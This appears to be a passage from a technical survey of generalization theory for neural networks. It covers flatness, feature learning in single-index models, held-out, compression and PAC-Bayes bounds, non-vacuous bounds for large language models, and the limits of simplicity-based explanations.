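Another approach doesn't require the weights to stay near their initial values. It studies whether any solution where gradient descent can settle will generalize. Such a solution must be flat, because gradient descent with step size η is unstable where the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian exceeds 2/η. With squared loss and noisy labels, flat two-layer ReLU networks with a single input variable cannot overfit. Qiao and Wang (2025) study whether this also holds for the logistic loss in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*

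On its own, flatness is not enough. For n equally spaced inputs and any labels, they construct a network that outputs +G or −G at each input to match its label. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most of order

(n²G + 1) e^(−G),

because the logistic loss is almost flat when the network is very confident. With n = 100 and G = 30, this is about 3 × 10^(−8). If random errors flip 20% of labels, a fresh label at the same input disagrees with the training label 32% of the time. The network's population risk is then about 9.6, compared with 0.5 for the best possible predictor.

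Flatness helps where the network is uncertain, because the logistic loss is clearly curved there and a flat solution cannot bend sharply. Qiao and Wang prove an excess risk of order n^(−2/5) on an interval that covers most of the region where the true label probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, where n is the number of training inputs in that interval. The risk is averaged over those inputs with fresh labels. This rate is the best possible for true functions whose slope has limited total variation, and it does not depend on the number of hidden units.

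The theorem needs several further conditions:

- the network's outputs are bounded;
- its training loss on the interval is no higher than that of the true function;
- its excess risk over the whole domain already tends to zero, however slowly.

The last condition holds if the norm of the weights grows more slowly than n and training reaches a loss no higher than the true function's. For instance, if the norm grows like n^0.9, the excess risk over the whole domain is of order n^(−0.04). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.69 for 10,000 examples, and flatness reduces it to 0.025 on the interval.

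Qiao and Wang acknowledge that they have no guarantee that gradient descent reaches such a solution. In their experiments with 400 hidden units, gradient descent did not converge to the overconfident networks, and larger steps gave simpler functions. Both the theorem and the experiments cover only a single input variable, far fewer than image or language models use.

### The cost of not learning features

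The main objection to the near-linear theory is that the hidden units barely change. In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, at the minimum width, each weight vector moves by at most γ²/16. With γ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.0006, while a starting vector with 784 entries has a length of about 28. Each unit therefore responds to almost the same random feature after training as before.

The two regression papers pair the units of the last hidden layer with opposite output weights so that the network's output starts at zero. This also makes the gradients of all earlier layers start at zero, so the limiting kernel comes from the last hidden layer alone. The theorems cover deep networks, but only by keeping them close to a model whose lower layers are fixed random features.

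Fixed features can require far more data than learned ones. Suppose the label is (v·x)², where v is an unknown direction of length 1 and the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. The average label is 1/d, so always predicting zero gives an average error of 1/d. The main term of Arora and colleagues' bound can be as large as 8.5/√n for this function, which falls below 1/d only when n exceeds 72d², or 72 million examples for d = 1,000. A network that could find v would have only 1,000 numbers to learn. Ji and Telgarsky cite a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that, for some functions, a three-layer network reaches a much lower test error than any kernel method with the same number of examples.

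Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe guarantees for networks that learn features as an important open problem.

### Finding a single direction

Some theorems describe SGD as it learns a feature. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyze a family of problems that includes single-index models. In these models, each input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is f(u·x) plus noise, where u is an unknown direction of length 1. The learner knows f and trains a single unit f(w·x) with squared loss, using each example once and rescaling w to length 1 after every step.

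The population risk depends only on the correlation c = w·u. When f is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), the risk is a constant minus a sum of terms a_j c^j, where a_j is positive if the polynomial of degree j appears in f and zero otherwise. The information exponent k is the lowest nonzero degree that appears in f.

This exponent matters because a random starting vector has a correlation c with u of only about 1/√d, and the slope of the risk there is proportional to c^(k−1). With steps of size η/d, each step raises c by (η/d)c^(k−1) on average, ignoring constants. For k = 1, the increase is constant, so about d/η steps are enough. For k = 2, c grows exponentially, which takes about (d log d)/η steps. For larger k, c stays near 1/√d for most of the run, which takes about d^(k/2)/η steps.

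Noise makes the cost higher still when k is at least 3. After T steps, random errors have moved c by about η√T/d, and this has to stay below the initial 1/√d. So η can be at most √(d/T), and substituting this into T = d^(k/2)/η gives

T = d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that about this many examples are necessary and sufficient for SGD, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for k ≥ 3 assumes steps small enough to control the noise. With that many examples and a positive initial correlation, c tends to 1, so the excess risk tends to zero. The loss is not convex, and the proof uses neither uniform convergence nor an ERM.

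The information exponent is 1 for the ReLU and the sigmoid, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z. With d = 1,000 and ignoring constants, SGD needs about 1,000 examples when the exponent is 1, 7,000 when it is 2, and 1,000,000 when it is 3. Removing the −3z from z³ − 3z lowers the exponent to 1, so a small change to the function can greatly change the number of examples needed. Once c is no longer small, the rest of training needs only about d examples for any k. For z³ − 3z, SGD therefore uses about 99.9% of the data to find a rough direction.

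### Smoothing and reusing examples

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound to two-layer networks and to ordinary SGD, which doesn't rescale the weights. But other gradient methods need fewer examples. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), smoothing the loss before taking gradients reduces the number of examples needed from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2) for k ≥ 2. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) shows that Langevin dynamics can recover the direction too.

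Plain SGD is slow because its gradient essentially multiplies the label by a function of the input. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that labels carry no signal of this kind below degree k. Transforming the labels can reveal a lower-degree signal. If y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x, then y is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is not, so cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any label transformation can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives its value as 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials.

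SGD can implicitly transform the labels if it uses each example twice. The first update adds a multiple of y·x to the weights, so by the second use w·x already depends on y, and the gradient is no longer simply proportional to the label. This reduces the number of samples needed to about d for any polynomial, up to logarithmic factors, provided the learning rate is chosen correctly. Otherwise, the information exponent still determines how many samples are needed.

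| Method for z³ − 3z | Examples needed | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of SGD | d² | 1,000,000 |
| One pass with smoothing | d^(3/2) | 32,000 |
| Two passes with a suitable learning rate | d | 1,000 |

Here a second pass over the data removes the need for most of the samples, whereas in stochastic convex optimization it could destroy the guarantee. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that reusing data also helps when the target function is even. Transforming the labels cannot lower the exponent below 2 for such a target, so it would not remove the factor of log d from the number of samples needed.

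These models capture feature learning in a very simple form. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on one direction, or on a few in the multi-index version. Ben Arous and colleagues also assume that the learner is given the function f. If it fits the wrong function, SGD may stop at an intermediate correlation with the direction or never find it. Photographs and text are far from Gaussian, and nobody knows how many directions their labels depend on.

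## Which guarantees give informative numbers for models in use?

The easiest way to get an informative guarantee for a trained network is to test it on held-out data. Suppose the network errs on 5.8% of n = 10,000 fresh examples. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, its population risk exceeds its test error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.012 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The population risk is therefore at most about 7.0%, and an exact binomial calculation lowers this bound to 6.2%. The number of weights, the shape of the loss and the training algorithm don't affect these bounds, because the test examples had no influence on the network.

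A test bounds the network's risk at 7.0%, but the only bound it gives on the excess risk is the same 7.0%. As with the training loss, finding a better network would show that this one falls short of the best, but no number of such comparisons can show that it doesn't.

A test also doesn't explain the error it measures. For the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, it correctly gives an error of 14% after training on true labels and 90% after training on random ones, but it doesn't show why the two errors differ.

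### Reusing a test set

The guarantee requires that the model was chosen without using the test examples. If a team instead trains 1,000 networks before looking at the test set and then picks the one with the lowest test error, the union bound raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is still small.

Reusing a test set does more damage when earlier scores guide later choices. For example, someone could test 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on 10,000 examples with two equally common labels, reverse the predictions of every one that scores below 50%, and combine them all by majority vote. After the reversals, the classifiers average only about 50.4% on the test set. Their majority vote scores about 60% on it, but is still only 50% accurate on new data.

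A bound can allow for such strategies by counting the models they could lead to. Each exact score on 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible values, so after 100 scores a fixed strategy can arrive at up to 10,001^100 different models. The margin is then

√( (100 ln 10,001 + ln 20) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.21.

Rounding each score to a whole percentage point lowers it to 0.15. These are worst-case figures, and a team that does not try to exploit the test set may overfit it far less.

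### Charging each model for its description

A held-out test also uses labelled examples that could have gone into training. Bounds computed from the training data avoid this, but they have to account for the model having been chosen using the same data. The finite-class bound does so by adding the same penalty for every model, and a weighted version adds a smaller penalty for some models.

Before seeing the data, give each model h a weight P(h), with a total of at most 1. Then let the bound for h fail with probability at most δP(h). Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives

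ε_h = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + ε_h. Equal weights of 1/|H| recover the one-sided finite-class bound. Unequal weights tighten the bound for some models and loosen it for others, and they work even for an infinite list of models.

A compression code gives a natural choice of the weights P(h). If the code describes h in C(h) bits, and no description is the beginning of another, the weights P(h) = 2^(−C(h)) add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then C(h) ln 2, so models with shorter descriptions get smaller bounds. The code has to be fixed before seeing the training data, but the bound holds for any training method.

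For a network that compresses to 800,000 bits (100 kilobytes), the bound on the gap is about 2.15 with 60,000 examples, which is vacuous. With the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the bound is 0.47. Both bounds apply to the compressed network, so any errors that compression introduces count as well.

The weighted bound can also limit excess risk, but only for a learner that minimizes R_n(h) + ε_h over all models. Such a learner satisfies

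R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(h*) + ε_(h*) ≤ R(h*) + ε_(h*) + (a term of order 1/√n).

If h* has an 800-bit description and n = 60,000, the excess risk is at most about 0.07, no matter how many complicated models the class contains. But this guarantee requires a global search over descriptions, and stopping short of the minimum adds an optimization error to the bound, as before. Researchers have computed bounds for real networks without this search, but those bounds apply only to the risk of the model at hand.

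### Randomized networks and PAC-Bayes

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single model with a probability distribution Q over models, and the weights with a prior distribution P. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

E_Q R(h) ≤ E_Q R_n(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same model, this divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the weighted one.

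Randomness helps when the network tolerates noise in its weights. Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained value is 0.5. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.001, Q needs a standard deviation of 0.001, and the weight adds 6.5 nats to the KL divergence between Q and the prior (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a standard deviation of 0.5 does no harm, the weight adds only 0.44 nats. But a million such weights would still add 440,000 nats, far too many for an informative bound with 60,000 examples, so Q has to stay very close to the prior for most weights.

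In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They adjusted the distribution Q to make the bound small. The guarantee covers the resulting randomized network, not the one that ordinary training produced.

Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU also changes the divergence, even though the network still computes the same function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best such rescaling. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this typically halves the bound and makes some vacuous bounds informative.

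### Language models, document by document

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α). The tokens in a document depend on one another, so each independent example has to be a whole document.

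GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, was trained on about 9 billion tokens from web pages. The trained network had a loss of 4.35 bits per token on new text, but its bound when stored in the ordinary way was 70.76, which is uninformative because uniform guessing has a loss of only 15.62. Restricting training to a random low-dimensional set of weight changes gave an informative bound, because a short list of coordinates then describes the whole model. The network trained this way had a bound of 12.12 bits per token and a measured loss of 10.53.

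The restricted network is a poor language model, and its text is often ungrammatical. Its loss is 6.2 bits higher, so on average it gives the correct next token a probability about 70 times lower. The bound on its next-token prediction error is 96.4%, barely below the 99.99% error rate of random guessing.

### Counting tokens

Training sets contain far more tokens than documents, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example. Given the text before it, the next token is a fresh draw from its conditional distribution, so the difference between its loss and the expected loss averages zero at every position. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences.

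With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound is informative for models that people actually use. For LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights stored at 2 bits each, the bound is 4.28 bits per token, against 14.97 for guessing, and the error in predicting the next token is at most 47.5%. The bounds for the 70-billion-weight version are worse, at 6.39 bits and 58.3%, although the larger model predicts the training text better. This is because the complexity term grows with the number of weights. Seven billion weights at 2 bits make √(C ln 2/(2n)) about 0.064. If α is 1/16, the loss has a range of about 19 bits, so the complexity term is about 1.2 bits per token, which leaves roughly 3.1 bits for the training loss. Ten times as many weights raise the complexity term to about 3.8 bits.

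These bounds reflect more than word frequencies. On the web-page data, GPT-2 small had a bound of 7.6 bits. A Markov chain, which predicts each token from a table of what followed the last few tokens, had a best bound of 10.5 bits, using one token of context. With two tokens of context, the bound rose to 15.3 bits because the table became so large.

The token-level bound covers a narrower quantity than population risk. It applies to newly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training text, not to new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the next token is often very uncertain, so a model can't do well on new draws by memorizing. They also find a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of this quantity and accuracy on other tasks. However, they compare only the four sizes of GPT-2, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

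### Using the variation in the loss

Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities allow for losses that swing across their whole range. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, prove an inequality that uses the variation actually observed on the training data. Let C be the description length of the model in nats divided by the number of tokens. Their bound is

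risk ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding the weights),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the value that the model itself expects. The √(2C) term pays for mixing in uniform guesses.

In the worked example, the model has 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, which is about the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. C is then about 0.1, and the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token. Typical training loss is around 2 nats, so the risk is at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. The main term of the older bound, ln V·√(C/2), is about 2.5 alone.

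They evaluated the bound at 99% confidence on Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model because the rounding damaged it too much. The bound fell with model size, much as the training loss did. But its two largest terms depend only on C, which stays the same if data and weights grow in proportion. Many developers now train smaller models on more data than this ratio suggests, which lowers the bound. With 200 tokens per weight and the other assumptions unchanged, the bound on the gap would be about 0.37 nats.

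### Certifying a small change to a large model

If a large model is fixed before the data arrive, the bound has to account only for the change that further training makes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to training in which the model writes answers to prompts and a program checks whether they are right.

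The method first trains a "teacher" by changing many of the roughly 4 billion weights in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model. It then trains a "student" to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The change takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to describe. Because the answers involve random sampling, the proof treats the random draws as an extra input, so each answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the draws and the model.

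The bounds are lower limits on the student's accuracy, and at 95% confidence they lie 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy. Description length and sample size account for most of the difference. For mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 prompts, the formula gives a gap of 11 points. For writing database queries, with 7,987 bits and 2.5 million prompts, it gives 6. On the reward used to train for database queries, which runs from −1 to 1, the paper reports a bound of 0.56, a measured value of 0.64 and a value of 0.04 for the untrained model. (By the paper's own formula, the bound should be about 0.52.)

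These numbers apply only to the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the teacher has no informative bound. The theorem also requires the base model to be independent of the prompts, but that model may already have seen some of the questions. Several of the data sets, including the exam collection MMLU, were public for years before Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026.

Optimized prompts are another kind of change with a small complexity penalty. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) leaves Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searches for the best instruction for detecting hate speech, penalizing each instruction more the less probable it is under a language model. The penalty for "Is this hate speech?" is 17.4 nats. With 160 labelled comments, the bound on this prompt's error rate is 46.8% at 90% confidence. Its test error is 11.2%.

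### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

All of these methods certify a compressed or randomized model. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify the original network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so

R(network) ≤ R(surrogate) + P(the two disagree).

Measuring disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels. (The surrogates used earlier for linear regression relied on explicit formulas for the trained weights, which this method does not need.)

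For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, the best error bound is 17.36% at 99% confidence. A norm-based bound for the same network is about 4 × 10^21 percent. The 17.36% bound uses a surrogate, a second ResNet-18 trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest, so it depends on a held-out test. Using compression bounds for the surrogate instead gives 35.06%, and using PAC-Bayes bounds gives 28.13%.

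Compression contributes little even to those two figures. The compressed surrogate starts from a network trained on half of the data, and the bound uses the other half. The best bound came from describing the later changes to this network in only about 0.03 kilobytes, and these changes improved it marginally if at all, so the second half of the data in effect served as a test set.

| Certified model | Data in the bound | Measured | Bound | For comparison |
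|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, restricted training (Lotfi and colleagues, documents) | 9 billion tokens in documents | 10.53 bits | 12.12 bits | Guessing: 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight (Lotfi and colleagues, tokens) | 1.2 trillion tokens | About 3.1 bits (estimated) | 4.28 bits | Guessing: 14.97 |
| Worked example at 3 bits per weight (Finzi and colleagues) | 20 tokens per weight | About 2 nats | About 3.8 nats | Guessing: 11 |
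| Qwen3.5-4B student, database queries (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.5 million prompts | Reward 0.64 | At least 0.56 as reported | Untrained: 0.04 |
| Prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash (Madras and colleagues) | 160 comments | 11.2% error | 46.8% error | Guessing: 50% |
| Small MNIST network (Bazinet and colleagues) | Labelled and unlabelled images | 0.50% error | 1.79% error | Guessing: 90% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (Bazinet and colleagues) | Labelled and unlabelled images | 5.84% error | 17.36% error | Guessing: 90% |

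Where fresh labelled data exist, a plain test gives tighter guarantees than this table's bounds on error rates and rewards. The ResNet-18 comparison used about 9,000 unlabelled images. With labels, the same images would give an error bound of about 6.4% instead of 17.36%. For the reinforcement-learning models, Zhu and colleagues also prove a held-out bound with no complexity term. With 4,096 fresh prompts, its margin is 2.4 points, and it would apply to the teacher as well as the student. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bound the risk of language models by counting the internal features active on a data set. They acknowledge that a plain Hoeffding bound on the fixed model would be numerically tighter, but defend their bound as a way to link generalization to the model's structure.

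### Training on each example once

Large language models typically see most of their training text only once. This makes the generalization gap much easier to handle, because the loss on a new batch, measured before the update, is a held-out loss. The weights w_t just before step t depend only on earlier batches, so their loss on the batch used in step t is an unbiased estimate of R(w_t).

The errors in these estimates average zero at every step, so Azuma's inequality applies to them too. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the average population risk over the run exceeds the average measured loss by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million examples, this margin is 0.0012 at 95% confidence. The bound has no complexity term, and it holds for non-convex losses and networks with any number of weights.

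The losses on the last few batches can estimate the final model's risk, because the weights change little over those batches. The estimate applies only to the mixture of text that the batches come from, so if developers save their best text for the end of training, it covers only that text. A second pass over the data brings back the original problem that the weights depend on the examples used to evaluate them.

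For a single pass, then, the open question is how far the model is from the best one in its class. Scaling laws offer an estimate. Finzi and colleagues use the form

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

which other researchers had fitted to the losses of many training runs. N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. For a fixed N, the term B/D^β is the loss that more data would remove. With β = 0.37, ten times as much data would cut it to 43% of its value.

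This is an extrapolation, and it describes only the networks that the usual training methods find. If every run with N weights misses a much better network of the same size, the shortfall is included in A/N^α or E and cannot be detected from the fit. One-pass training therefore doesn't make the optimization error easier to bound.

The loss curve also limits how much information training can have put into the weights. Suppose a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who trains an identical copy of the model as the text arrives. Each token then takes as many nats to send as the model's loss on it before the update. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the final model, so subtracting the nats needed to encode the text with the final model from the total sent gives an estimate of the information in the weights. If the loss during training averages 0.1 nats per token above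 its final value, the weights hold about 0.1 nats per training token, regardless of the number of weights.

For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate grew roughly as the square root of N, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to N, so the information per token falls as models grow. At Pythia's sizes, counting bits per weight still gives a smaller bound, but they expect the loss-curve method to give the smaller one starting at around 20 to 30 billion weights. They acknowledge that the argument assumes the shape of the loss curve without explaining it.

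### Why no bound is tight for every model

When a class can fit any labels, no formula can take any training set and any trained network and return a number close to the true gap. Suppose there are vastly more possible inputs than training examples, and a coin flip fixes the label of each input. One learner has the true labelling built in and always returns it, so its risk is 0. Another copies the training labels and fills in the rest with its own coin flips, so its risk is about 0.5.

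Both cases give the same joint distribution over training sets and the random labellings that fit them, so a bound that uses only the training set and the trained model cannot distinguish the two learners. To be valid for the learner that guesses, the bound must usually be close to 0.5 or higher, which is far too large for the learner that has the correct answer.

According to Zhang and Louis's *Position* (2025), Gastpar and colleagues showed in 2023 that no bound can be uniformly tight in overparameterized settings. In a later paper, the same group found that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss is stable enough under changes to the sample, but not for some unstable algorithms.

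Compression bounds are consistent with this because they can be tight only for models that have short descriptions in the chosen code, and most models do not. A random labelling of many inputs has no short description, so the weighted bound is vacuous for both learners. A held-out test can distinguish the two learners because it uses fresh data.

### Do the bounds track generalization?

A valid bound might still be little help in explaining why a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis tested this by making small changes to training that hardly affect test error. For a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the path norm started near 10^5 with one optimizer and near 0.1 with another. Lowering the second optimizer's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 10^5 and 10^6. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but was nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10,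 even though their test errors clearly differed.

They also examined the terms of a compression bound for image networks. The complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, while the compressed network's training error was large and rose toward its test error. So the bound was close to the test error mainly because the compressed network, unlike the original, fitted the training data badly. This weakens the claim that compression explains the original network's performance, though it does not make the bound invalid.

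One bound did increase with the difficulty of the data. It uses the probability that random weights fit the training set, the same kind of quantity that Madhow and Wang bounded from below. But Zhang and Louis compute this probability with an approximation that leaves out feature learning and the choice of optimizer, so the bound can't explain why one training method works better than another.

### Is a preference for simple models enough?

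Some researchers think the puzzle of overparameterized networks is largely solved. Lotfi and colleagues argue that networks can fit random labels but are biased toward the correct ones, and that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are tighter when this bias is present, without excluding any model. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author, made the case more fully in 2025. In this view, a learner can safely use a very large model class as long as it has a soft bias toward simple models.

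The weighted bound supports part of this argument. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes at least about 166,000 bits on average to describe. The bound on its gap is then above 1, which guarantees nothing. A network that learned a short rule from the same number of true labels could have a small bound, even if it belongs to the same class of networks. This answers the objection that any class able to fit random labels must be too large for useful guarantees.

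The bound favors simple networks because of the coding scheme a researcher chose, not because of the training algorithm. It gives a useful guarantee for a simple network if training finds one, but doesn't explain why gradient descent should find it. It also doesn't limit excess risk unless the learner globally minimizes the combined objective. The networks people use are often too large for the bound to be informative until someone compresses them, which sometimes greatly reduces their accuracy, as with GPT-2 small.

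Some models also generalize without being simple in this sense. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stores the noise from every training example in its weights, yet it errs on only about 4 new examples in 100,000. Models that fit label noise are a clearer example. If one label in five is wrong at random and a model fits them all, the wrong labels can be identified from the model. Encoding that information takes at least 0.72 bits per example on average, whatever the code, so the complexity penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples. The weighted bound on the gap therefore stays at about 0.50 or more at every sample size, although under benign overfitting the true gap is 0.2 and the excess risk is close to zero.
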